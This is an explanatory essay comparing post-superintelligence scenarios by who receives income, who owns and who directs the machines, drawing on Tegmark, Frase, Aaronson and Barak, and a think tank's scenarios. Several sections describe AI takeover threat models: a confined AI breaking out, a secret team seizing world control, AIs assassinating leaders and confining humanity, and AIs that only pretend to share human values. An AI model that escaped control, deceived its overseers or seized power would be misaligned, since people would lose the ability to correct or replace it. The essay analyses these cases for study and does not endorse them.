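# Shared Wealth or Concentrated Control After Superintelligence: Which Outcomes Are Distinct and Realistic

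## What can be shared or concentrated after superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Combined with capable robots, it could do most of the work that people now do for pay. This raises the questions of who would receive the income from that work and who, or what, would decide what the machines do. Writers have imagined futures in which everyone lives well on a share of the output, a few owners or officials keep it, or the machines run things for their own purposes. The physicist Max Tegmark alone has described twelve such outcomes. Writers often use words like "shared" and "abundance" for arrangements that would leave ordinary people in quite different positions.

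### Machines, capital and power

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less demanding than superintelligence and means AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that very fast AI progress could bring, sets the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also include full robotics. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who lives on a wage. If AI can do only intellectual work, people will still be needed, and paid, to fix pipes and turn patients in their beds. If robots can do those jobs too, there may be no job left that pays enough to live on.

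Capital means produced things used in production, such as data centres, robots and factories, and also the financial claims on them. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to capital's owners, and the labour share is the part paid for work. If a country earns $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is profit and interest, its capital share is 40 per cent. If machines did all the work, the capital share would be close to 100 per cent, and people without capital would live on what others gave them. Economists dispute how far the share would rise. But Trammell and Ho point out that even if many well-paid jobs survived, a much larger capital share would still make incomes more unequal.

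A unipolar world has one dominant centre of power, such as a government, a company or an AI system, while a multipolar world has several that check one another. The extreme unipolar case is a "singleton". *Paths to singleton* defines this as a single superintelligent agent in control of everything, and predicts that it would last once it existed. Neither term specifies how well everyone else lives. Three rival owners could check one another and leave everyone else with nothing, while a single world government could pay every person a generous income.

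### Why the speed of the jump matters

The number of centres of power probably depends a good deal on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes the two usual cases: a swift, radical "hard takeoff" and a slower, more incremental "soft takeoff", which produces relatively stable machines that do not go through runaway cycles of self-improvement.

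A hard takeoff favours whichever firm is ahead. Suppose one firm is six months ahead of another when its AI system becomes good enough to take over the research, which then runs ten times as fast. That is roughly the speedup implied by *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. The follower needs six more months to reach the same point. By then the leader has made five more years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, so the gap has grown from six months to five years. If research had sped up by only a fifth, the gap would have grown to about seven months.

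With a five-year lead, the front-runner might break into its rival's computers or build weapons the rival cannot counter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and thought a head start of a few months could produce one. In a slow takeoff, competitors have time to copy the leader's methods, hire away its staff and buy their own chips. Governments also have time to legislate. Parliaments do not work faster just because machines speed up research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

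The argument assumes that the follower stays six months behind and that research can go ten times faster. If the follower can copy or steal the leader's model within two weeks, the same tenfold speed-up creates a gap of only about five months of progress at the normal pace. A tenfold speed-up is also easier to believe for mathematics and software than for drug trials, which take time to show results in patients. A soft takeoff doesn't guarantee many competing powers either. Bostrom thought the leading project might well gain a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff, because he expected growth to become exponential once the system was doing most of the work of improving itself. Takeoff speed therefore changes the odds, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't determine the outcome.

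### The town and its factory

Income, ownership and control are easiest to distinguish in a small example. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, one automated factory, run and repaired by robots, produces all the output, and nobody has a job. The factory makes a profit of $100 million a year. Whoever owns or controls it, $60 million goes to the townspeople, or $60,000 a household, and the factory's founder keeps the other $40 million. Incomes are the same under every arrangement, but the arrangements differ in what happens if the founder decides to stop paying the townspeople.

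Suppose one person owns the whole factory and sends each household a cheque every month. If she stops, the households have no contract to enforce in court, and they cannot strike because none of them works there. Trammell and Ho describe a hopeful version, a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which rich robot-owners keep giving because each will cooperate only with others who also give. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

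The town does better if a tax pays for the cheques, as under a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. A founder who stops paying the tax is then breaking the law, and the households can vote for a council that will collect it. But the households still depend on the council's willingness to side with people whose labour it no longer needs, and on the factory staying inside the town limits. Trammell and Ho think people can be too pessimistic about that willingness. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour the market does not value highly, and this need not end.

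**Non-voting shares.** The households could instead own 60 per cent of the factory through shares that carry dividends but no votes. Their claim would follow the company if it moved away, and the founder could no longer pay herself a dividend without paying them one. She would still decide whether to pay any dividend, and she could keep the profits in the company for years or sell the factory's output cheaply to another firm she alone owns. The households could sue, or sell their shares to anyone who expected dividends to resume, but both remedies need a working court and the sale might not raise much.

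**Voting shares.** If the same 60 per cent carries votes, the households can dismiss the founder as manager and appoint someone who will pay. This is the first arrangement in which they control the machines as well as receive income from them. They need a majority, or at least a block large enough to influence decisions. With 40 per cent, they would lose every vote the founder contested. The 1,000 households must also act together, which small shareholders seldom do. A public fund could hold the shares and vote them as a block, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratically run fund might give citizens more say than scattered private holdings would. However, the town would then have to monitor the fund's managers. If the founder ignores the vote and changes the locks, the households again need the police to enforce their rights.

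Suppose instead that the town hall has a switch that cuts the factory's power. The town could use it without going to court, even if it owned no shares. If the payments stopped, the town would shut down the factory, which would also cut off the founder's $40 million. Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike in which people switch off capital instead of withdrawing their labour. In their version, each citizen owns particular machines, fitted with a device to direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. They admit that this may sound cartoonish, and that the risks for critical infrastructure would be immense if it went wrong.

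The switch has other weaknesses. The town loses its own $60 million whenever it uses the switch, so the threat is believable only if the households have saved enough to outlast the founder. An off-switch alone can stop production but cannot make the factory produce for the town. The founder also has good reason to build a second factory out of the town's reach or to have the switch quietly disconnected. With a superintelligence advising her, she might well succeed.

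Real companies already separate income, ownership and control in much this way. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how its shares divide these rights. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with full economic rights and almost no votes, like the town with its non-voting 60 per cent. Public shareholders get one vote a share, but their combined votes can never exceed 49.9 per cent, and the company warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries the other 50.1 per cent and no right to income. Another single share, also without income, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the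 board. The co-founders therefore control just over half of the votes, although their ordinary shares come to roughly a tenth of the company on the figures in the filing.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the business as of October 2025, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent, but the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time. The percentages will have shifted since, because OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The Foundation's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but its stake does not yet provide an income to anyone in particular. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*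 (2026) put its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.025 per cent of what it held.

### Distinct and realistic

As the town example shows, two scenarios are distinct if they differ in who receives the income, who owns the machines, who directs them, or whether the recipients can enforce their claim. Renaming the founder's cheque a "citizen's dividend" would not create a new scenario. A tax that compelled her to send the same cheque would, because households would receive the same amount but could invoke the law if she stopped paying.

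A scenario is realistic if it can be reached from the present and something would keep it in place. Any rich owner could start sending voluntary cheques tomorrow, but almost nothing would keep them coming. The switch might hold an owner to her word for a long time, but she first has to let somebody install it, and she is more likely to agree while she still needs the town for something. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about whole societies, arguing that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

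Whatever keeps a good arrangement in place could also keep a bad one in place. Lock-in is the usual term for a state of affairs that can last a very long time because nobody can change it. A scenario that is realistic in this sense may still be unlikely, awful, or both.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Nobody has built the equivalent of the town's factory yet. The leading AI systems write software and operate computers for their users, and by early 2025 the best models were outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. Several firms are close to the lead. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI losing ground to Anthropic among business customers, while Google's newest model gained market share and Amazon released an open one. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75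 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the rise in its share price by 4 December implies a value near $2.2 trillion. OpenAI is still private, and a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put its value at $1.25 trillion. Their larger rivals and suppliers are listed companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) valued Microsoft at $3.7 trillion, Nvidia at $3.5 trillion, Google's owner Alphabet at $3.3 trillion and Amazon at $2.8 trillion. Dividing the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI equally among everyone alive would give each person a one-time payment of only a little over $400.

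## What are Tegmark's twelve outcomes, and who holds wealth and power in each?

The best-known list of futures after superintelligence comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Chapter 5 of his book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve ways the next 10,000 years might go. In a Science Friday radio interview, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he said he wanted people to think about which future they would like, because a society that doesn't know what it is aiming for is unlikely to get it. He doesn't present the twelve as forecasts or claim that they cover every possibility.

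*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the institute, summarises each outcome in a sentence or two. The summaries are fairly clear about who is in charge but vaguer about wealth, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

| Outcome | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control? | Who gets the wealth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, several | The AIs, within property law | Mostly the AIs; people live on what they own |
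| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI | Everyone, as the AI provides |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People | Everyone, through free goods and a basic income |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | The AI blocks rival superintelligences; people run the rest | Whoever human politics favours |
| Protector god | Yes, hidden | The AI, while people feel in charge | Left open; the AI steers towards happiness |
| Enslaved god | Yes | The people who confine it | Whoever those people choose |
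| Conquerors | Yes | The AIs | The AIs; humans are dead |
| Descendants | Yes | The AIs | The last humans live well, then the AIs keep everything |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | The AI; people get their upkeep |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | Whoever the state favours |
| Reversion | No | People in a pre-technological society | People, but there is little to share |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | Nobody |

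A superintelligence exists in eight of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, and people control it only in the one he calls "enslaved god." In the other seven, people might be rich, comfortable, deceived or dead, but they can't replace the superintelligence if it treats them badly.

Tegmark compares the outcomes by whether people survive, whether they are safe and happy, and whether they are in control, but ownership is not one of his headings. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett complains that the book has more detail on the Milky Way than on machine-learning systems, let alone their role in global capitalism. The complaint is a little unfair to the fifth chapter, where property is the main difference between two of the utopias, but it does apply to the enslaved god outcome, where who owns the machine matters most.

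### Living on land in the libertarian utopia

In the libertarian utopia, ordinary people share the Earth with cyborgs (human-machine hybrids), uploads (human minds copied into computers) and superintelligent AIs. They coexist peacefully because of property rights, and the AIs own most of the wealth.

Machines could gradually become owners, and the sive.rs reading notes on *Life 3.0* describe one way this could happen. If the law held a self-driving car liable for its own accidents, the car would need insurance, and lawmakers might then let it own money and property too. Computers that invested better than people could end up owning most of the economy. Tegmark points out that corporations, which also aren't human, already own most of the economy.

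People in this world live on what they own, above all land. Once human labour no longer limits production, robots can make more of almost anything except land, so land becomes very expensive compared with goods. A family with an inherited farm could sell or lease a corner of it to the machines, perhaps for solar panels, and live comfortably on the payments for ever, but a family that rents a flat has no land to sell or lease. No one is obliged to support people without property, and some of them may die. A person or an upload could also have so many descendants that each inherits barely enough to live on.

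Tegmark's main objection is that machines that need nothing from people may not respect their property. An AI that buys land with an annuity promises to keep paying, but it would be far cleverer than the seller and probably stronger than any court. People who lend money to a bank can at least expect it to want depositors next year, while the AI would need nothing more from the seller. Even if the law held, a superintelligence might talk landowners into signing contracts they did not understand. An AI could still have a reason to obey property law, since it relies on the same law in its dealings with other AIs, but this protects humans only if the AIs can't agree on separate rules for them.

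The arrangement also needs several AIs to remain roughly equal. Tegmark asks why that balance should last for millennia, when the AIs might merge or the smartest might take over. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this question in his sceptical review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias. He finds it hard to see why several AIs would naturally become one, and says related systems have not usually done so. Even if Hanson is right, a stable balance among the AIs protects people only if some of them have a reason to take people's side.

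### Plenty without a say

The benevolent dictator is a single AI that runs the world for people's benefit. It has ended poverty, disease and crime, and split the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including a knowledge sector, a party sector, several religious ones and a traditional one where residents grow their own food without fear of famine. The rules that apply everywhere include bans on harming other people, evading the AI's surveillance, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules. Offenders go to a prison sector for retraining or get "the instant death penalty", according to sive.rs.

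Tegmark objects that people have lost any say in where their civilisation goes, though their incomes give them little to complain about. Some residents resent the surveillance or want more children than the AI allows, and others find a life of organised pleasure hollow.

The dictator may not stay benevolent. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, argues that while machines are fairly dumb, human goals will prevail in the end, and people need only worry about how much trouble the machines cause first. With a superintelligence, the machine's goals would prevail, because intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals. Its designers would have to get it to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them as it repeatedly rewrote itself. People often change their goals as they grow up, and Tegmark admitted in the book that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals,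 or whether it was possible. The residents would depend on the dictator's continued goodwill, with no government to appeal to if they lost it.

Several other outcomes distribute power the same way and differ mainly in the AI's goals. The protector god looks after people secretly, so many doubt it exists. According to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0* study guide, the drawback is that people's freedom is illusory. The zookeeper keeps some people alive but gives them little beyond necessities. The conquerors kill everyone. The descendants gently phase out humans, who come to see them as worthy children. Tegmark considers these last two outcomes "remarkably similar" because they differ only in how the AIs treat the final human generations. He also worries that the robot children might only pretend to share human values. Hanson replied that his own children have never given him any assurance that they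 truly share his values either.

Of these AIs, the gatekeeper leaves people the most freedom. It interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and otherwise leaves politics to humans. As a result, technology never advances past a certain point.

### The egalitarian utopia and the novel behind it

Tegmark's egalitarian utopia has no private property. Without patents or copyrights, anyone can use any design, and robots will build it for free. According to Shortform's *How AI Could Make a Post-Scarcity Society Possible*, the robots constantly produce surplus wealth, which lets the government pay everyone a basic income.

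Tegmark took the idea from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, but his version differs from the original society in ways that matter here. *Manna* describes two countries with similar robots. In the United States, a small group owns the land and the machines, and robots keep the unemployed in cheap housing blocks called terrafoam, out of sight of the rich. In Australia, everyone lives a life that the narrator compares to a luxury cruise with the fare paid for life.

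The Australian society began as a company, 4GC, Inc. Its founder, the American Eric Renson, raised $1 trillion by selling shares to a billion people at $1,000 each. He spent $250 billion of it on 1.5 million square miles of the outback, then bought mines, factories and other companies and built automated plants to make more robots. About $600 billion was enough to make a billion people self-sufficient. Australia's citizens later chose to join the project, and the rest of the continent merged into it.

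The novel's prices are unrealistically low. They work out to about $260 an acre for land, with a little under an acre per shareholder, and $600 per person for everything that person will ever need. A real buyer on that scale would push up the price of every mine and factory it bid for. Anthropic alone, at its share price in early December 2026, would have cost more than twice Renson's trillion dollars.

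The company owns the land, the robots and the raw materials, despite the novel's slogan that "Nothing is owned", and each resident can use one equal share. That share brings 1,000 credits a week to spend on goods from a catalogue. Housing costs between 100 and 500 credits a week, and clothes cost almost nothing. The robots produce everything for free, so the credits exist to ration energy and other scarce resources. People keep their possessions until they die or return them for recycling. This is shared ownership, which gives residents a stronger claim on wealth than a basic income would.

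Ownership is also limited to a billion shareholders, about a sixth of humanity when Brain published the novel. The narrator escapes terrafoam only because his father had bought two shares years before. The narrator gives the spare share to his roommate, but everyone in the building whose parents didn't invest stays behind.

Who holds power is harder to judge. Residents direct the robots' output with their credits, including for shared projects. In Brain's story, millions of people pledged credits towards a hotel in orbit, volunteers designed the space elevators to reach it, and the robots built them. New arrivals also learn about voting, but they must sign Renson's nine principles before they can enter. These include "Obey the rules" and "Nothing is anonymous". The system logs every walk through the park and anyone who looks up the walk. Offenders go for re-education. In the chapters on how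 the society began, Brain writes far more about what people can order than about how they would change a principle or remove whoever enforces it.

Tegmark worries that a society like this may end up building a superintelligence. The chapter's closing summary, which Innovation Vista reproduces, attributes the absence of superintelligence to a "lack of incentives to build it". *Manna* gives a good reason to doubt this explanation. Brain insists that creative people don't work for money, and cites Einstein and the Wright brothers. His Australians have unlimited free time and get research facilities from the robots on request. It would take only one group of enthusiasts curious to see whether they could build one. A gatekeeper could stop them, but then the society would contain a superintelligence that its citizens did not control.

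### The enslaved god and its keepers

In the last of the four outcomes that matter most for wealth and power, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. Conn notes that these can be used for "good or bad depending on the human controllers". According to SuperSummary, Tegmark thought some AI researchers aimed for this outcome by default.

The story that opens the book shows how small the group of controllers could be. A secret team inside a company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it in a locked room with no internet connection. On a Friday morning, Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems. By that night it can do paid online piecework, which soon earns about a million dollars a day. The team then launches a media company with films made by Prometheus, and within three months the company takes in more than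 $100 million a day. Eventually the team takes over the world without the agreement of anyone outside it. The chief executive chose the members partly for their idealism, and they take part because they are convinced that someone less idealistic will do it first if they don't. They keep the plan secret because powerful governments would try to shut the team down or steal its code if they found out.

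The AI in this arrangement might break out, and if it is conscious, its keepers are enslaving it. Keeping it locked up also means using less of its ability, so technology would lag behind what a free AI could achieve.

There may also be more than one such AI. If two countries each control one and neither is certain which is stronger, the country that believes it is ahead has a reason to attack now, because a few weeks of research might give the other the lead. Tegmark feared that this temptation would lead to an awful war that left a single "enslaved god". If so, any division of benefits the countries had negotiated would last only until one of them won. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar temptation for decades without acting on it, partly because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in one strike. The danger depends on whether a leading AI could disarm its rival that completely.

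Even a secure controller has to govern itself for a very long time, and the book describes four trade-offs in doing so. The first is centralisation, because a single leader is efficient, but power corrupts and the succession may go wrong. The second concerns inner threats, since some of the controllers may collude to seize power, or the group may decay into bureaucracy and factions. The third concerns outer threats, since outside forces, including the AI, might change the leadership's values, but leaders whom nobody can influence stop learning. The fourth is goal stability, which requires aims firm enough to keep a utopia from drifting into a dystopia but flexible enough to cope with new technology. Tegmark's example of a long-lived institution is the Catholic Church, which some critics think has changed too little and others think has changed too much.

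These trade-offs remain even if the controllers are elected. Elections help guard against corrupt leaders and bad successions, but they also open the leadership to outside influence, and a superintelligence that could talk to every voter individually would be a powerful source of it. A constitution that barred the AI from politics would help, but only if officials could still notice violations while relying on the AI's advice for everything else.

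### A superintelligence that belongs to everyone

In *Life 3.0*, the egalitarian utopia contains no superintelligence. Its robots can build houses and grow food, but they are only as intelligent as that society needs. Some people nonetheless read it as a future in which everyone shares the benefits of superintelligence. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), for example, combines it with the libertarian utopia in a table of futures with superintelligent AI, and describes the pair as peaceful co-existence "with or without private property and UBI".

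So the list has no separate entry for a superintelligence that everybody owns or governs. That case can only fall under the enslaved god, the only outcome in which people control the machine. The same entry would then cover control by a chief executive, a dictator, a company in which every adult on Earth has one vote, or an elected world assembly. In the example of the town and its factory, the entry would be the same whether the founder or the households ran the plant. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* assumes that the AI carries out the wishes of "human elites".

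Tegmark does ask in the book whether one person or group should choose a superintelligence's goals, or whether humanity could find goals that are a good compromise for everyone. He told Science Friday that everybody has to be in that conversation and that it "can't just be left to tech geeks like me". But choosing an AI's goals doesn't mean keeping control of it. If all of humanity agreed on a set of goals, built them into an AI and gave up control of it, the result would be a benevolent dictator whose goals everyone had approved. People who later found a mistake or changed their minds would have no way to revise the goals.

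Tegmark's word "enslaved" makes shared control sound like imprisonment, and it also doesn't fit every AI that people could control. Designers might give an AI the disposition to accept correction from an elected body, without confining it. His objections about breakout and slavery would then carry less weight than his four points about government. Those four points don't show that broad control is impossible, but they do show that it would take more than giving everyone a vote.

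### How much depends on a sudden takeoff

In Tegmark's story, the Omegas take over the world in only months because nobody else is anywhere near building an AI like Prometheus. In the chapter before the twelve outcomes, he notes that in his intelligence-explosion stories, AI goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman in days and one entity ends up controlling the Earth. He acknowledges major controversy over both features, then discusses slower takeoffs and worlds with several powers.

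Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias mostly criticizes the sudden version. He argues that it would require a simple, undiscovered design that makes a computer much better at thinking in general and then lets it learn any particular skill with modest data and hardware. People don't learn this way. Students mostly acquire specific skills and struggle to transfer them, even from a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. In most technologies, the leading team also has only a modest lead. Hanson grants that a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but he says that possibility is no reason to expect anyone to find one.

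Evidence since 2017 partly supports both Tegmark and Hanson. AI companies found that one general design, trained on enormous amounts of text, could learn a huge range of tasks without being programmed for them, which is closer to Tegmark's guess than to Hanson's. But the training needs vast data centres, and no team has pulled away from its rivals over a weekend, as the Omega Team does in Tegmark's story. An enslaved god with a single unnoticed owner therefore looks less likely than in the story, and a contest among several well-known owners looks more likely. This evidence doesn't settle what would happen if AI research sped up sharply.

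Tegmark recommends a basic income as the simplest way to support people who have lost their jobs. Hanson also objects that Tegmark doesn't specify which level of government would pay it, or whether that government could draw on the assets that will be valuable once AI does the work. The town would have the same problem if its factory moved away. Renson's company avoids the problem because it buys the assets first.

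### What people wanted

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on the first 14,866 people to answer an online questionnaire accompanying the book. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve societies they would prefer. SuperSummary reports that the egalitarian utopia was the most popular in a poll Tegmark conducted. People who seek out a questionnaire about superintelligence are not a representative sample of the public, and a short description of a society with free goods and no superintelligence leaves out most of the reasons to worry about that society.

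The Future of Life Institute has since surveyed 2,000 US adults. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is better evidence of public opinion, though the institute has a position to defend. Three-quarters of respondents wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable.

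The institute now wants a ban on superintelligence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) announced an appeal for one, signed by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and by people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A ban that held would rule out eight of Tegmark's twelve outcomes. In *Life 3.0* he thought that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology broadly, because any group that kept it would gain the wealth and power to take over. A ban on superintelligence alone would be much narrower. It would still allow ordinary AI and robots, which are all that his egalitarian utopia requires.

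## Which of the proposed scenarios differ from one another?

Tegmark compared his twelve futures by whether people survive, live well and stay in charge. Other writers started from different questions. Some of their scenarios are the same as his under new names, while others share a name with a quite different scenario.

### Other ways to divide the future

In *Four Futures*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Peter Frase (2012) assumes that machines can do all the work. He distinguishes four scenarios by whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and whether society is equal or hierarchical. Communism combines abundance with equality, as in *Star Trek*, where a "replicator" can make any object. Rentism has the same replicators, but an elite owns the designs and charges a licence fee each time someone uses one. Under socialism, resources are scarce and everyone has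 a right to a ration of them. Under exterminism, resources are also scarce, but a rich minority hoards them and may eventually kill the poor, whose work it no longer needs.

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak distinguish scenarios by how far AI advances and whether the result is good. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did but remains a tool. Poverty falls in Futurama, while AI-Dystopia brings mass unemployment and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia, AIs far more capable than humans act like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe out humanity.

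Nick Bostrom's contrast between a singleton and a multipolar world depends on the number of centres of power. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses two variables. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, these are how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it. Its five scenarios have two endings each:

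- **Plateau:** A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem
- **Big AI:** The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail
- **Diplomacy:** Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause
- **Arms Race:** Hot War or Multipolar World
- **Take-off:** The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control

### Different names for the same arrangement

Rentism and AI-Dystopia describe nearly the same world. A small elite owns the machines, or the right to use them, and most people have little left to sell. Aaronson and Barak worry that AI will take away people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. Frase similarly suggests that surveillance drones could replace the police who protect the elite's property. He writes more about licences, but a household would be about as poor in either world and about as powerless to change that.

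Judging by *Manna*, the novel behind it, Tegmark's egalitarian utopia is closer to Frase's socialism than to his communism, though it first looks like communism. Under Frase's socialism, everyone receives a wage as a human right and uses it to buy an allowance of energy and resources for the replicators. The 1,000 credits a week in *Manna* serve the same purpose. Frase's communism and socialism both give people an equal claim on what the machines make, but they differ in how much is available and whether a state has to ration it.

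*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the think tank's ten endings in full. The two endings of Take-off have more in common than their titles suggest. In The Cognitive Revolution, most countries pay a basic income, and everyone is healthier and safer. Governments keep some control at first. The AI systems regularly consult people but "no longer act solely in human interest" and sometimes divert resources to mathematical problems they enjoy solving. In Loss of Control, AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders and build a successor that takes over the world. It leaves people a network of safe zones, together the size of North America, which they can never leave. They have flawless health and everything they need there, but only 220 million people remain by 2196.

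The difference between these two endings would matter a great deal to anyone living through them, since the second begins with murders and ends with confinement. But in both, the AIs run the world, people live comfortably, and nobody can make the AIs change course. The endings differ in how much the AIs happen to care about people, and people cannot make them care more.

The two endings of Big AI differ in whether a government can still overrule the owners of the leading AI companies. It can in The Agent Economy but not in Silicon Blackmail, though ownership and every household's income could be identical in both. In each ending, three American companies hold about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI. In The Agent Economy, their profits soar, unemployment rises, and they face growing political pressure. In Silicon Blackmail, they discover that they can resist that pressure. They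 warn that they may withdraw from Europe over a data protection law, and the EU waters it down. Then they threaten to leave American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Elections continue, but legislators learn to write laws that won't provoke the companies.

### Futurama or AI-Dystopia?

Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on the same technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the world of cyborgs was among the scenarios, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers being a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

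Suppose three companies own all the AI, medicine becomes almost free, and half the workforce loses its jobs. A patient and a laid-off accountant could agree on all these facts and still give the scenario different names.

This makes forecasts of the five worlds hard to interpret. In late 2025, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a running forecast for 2050 with 245 participants, gave Futurama 30.6 per cent, AI-Dystopia 24.4 per cent and Singularia 19 per cent. A few months earlier, it gave Paperclipalypse 16.5 per cent and AI-Fizzle 11.8 per cent. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a play-money market that its moderators are due to settle in 2150, gave AI-Dystopia only 9 per cent in December 2025, with Singularia at 38 and Futurama at 36. The longer horizon may explain some of the gap, but two forecasters who expect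 the same owners and the same incomes could also bet on different worlds.

The figures for AI-Fizzle now look too high. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson himself as writing in September 2026 that the Singularity "has already started", though it is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. Plateau also looks doubtful, since in that scenario progress levels off by late 2026.

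### Different arrangements under the same name

Bostrom's "singleton" covers any single decision-maker at the highest level, such as an elected world government, a dictator or an AI. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a decision tree of AI outcomes, separates some of these cases. An AI with "intent alignment" reliably follows its operator's wishes, while one with "value alignment" follows an impersonal system of values. In the tree, value alignment leads to "The Singleton", and a single intent-aligned superintelligence leads to "The World State". Both are singletons in Bostrom's sense, but only The World State has someone giving the orders.

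The term "multipolar" is just as imprecise. In his 2014 book, Bostrom thought that cheap digital workers in a multipolar world could push wages below what a person needs to live on, while people who owned capital might do very well.

The number of developers isn't a reliable guide to the outcome either. Diplomacy can end with only a few licensed firms and the most generous sharing scheme of the ten endings. In Take-off, AIs end up running the world even though American and Chinese companies compete and anyone can download powerful models.

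Rentism also covers two cases, because the elite may or may not end up supporting everyone else. Its owners live on licence fees, but people who have lost their jobs can't pay them. Frase thinks the owners might have to tax their own profits and hand the money back to consumers, perhaps as a guaranteed income. Each company would want the others to pay, so the tax might never pass, and the elite would then keep what it had. Frase also asks why people who can replicate anything would need customers. One of his answers is that they would want power over others, in which case they might pay people to be servants.

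"Abundance for all" is probably the most misleading label. In Singularia, everyone has unlimited abundance because the AIs choose to provide it, and if they lost interest, nobody could do anything about it. In Frase's communism, a household with its own replicator and free energy could keep making what it needed unless somebody stronger took the replicator away. Licensed Utopia falls between these cases. AI companies pay licence fees and a 25 per cent AI tax, and the countries that signed the treaty divide the money by a formula based on population and development needs. A company that refused to pay could lose its licence, but citizens have no claim on the companies and depend on their governments to pass the money on.

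Abundance makes generosity cheaper. If the factory in the town example made ten times as much profit, the founder could send the same cheques with 6 per cent of it instead of 60, but the households would still have no way to make the founder send them.

### Seven outcomes

Tegmark, Frase, Aaronson and Barak, and the Centre for Future Generations together describe 31 futures. Twenty-six of them fit into seven groups, based on who directs the machines and what everyone else can enforce. "Lesser machines" are AI and robots that fall short of superintelligence.

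| Outcome | What can ordinary people enforce? | With superintelligence | With lesser machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules and people get nothing | Nothing | Conquerors; zookeeper; Paperclipalypse | None |
| AI rules and people live well | Nothing | Benevolent dictator; protector god; descendants; Singularia; The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | None |
| A few people rule and keep the gains | Very little | Enslaved god with selfish keepers | 1984; rentism; exterminism; AI-Dystopia; Silicon Blackmail |
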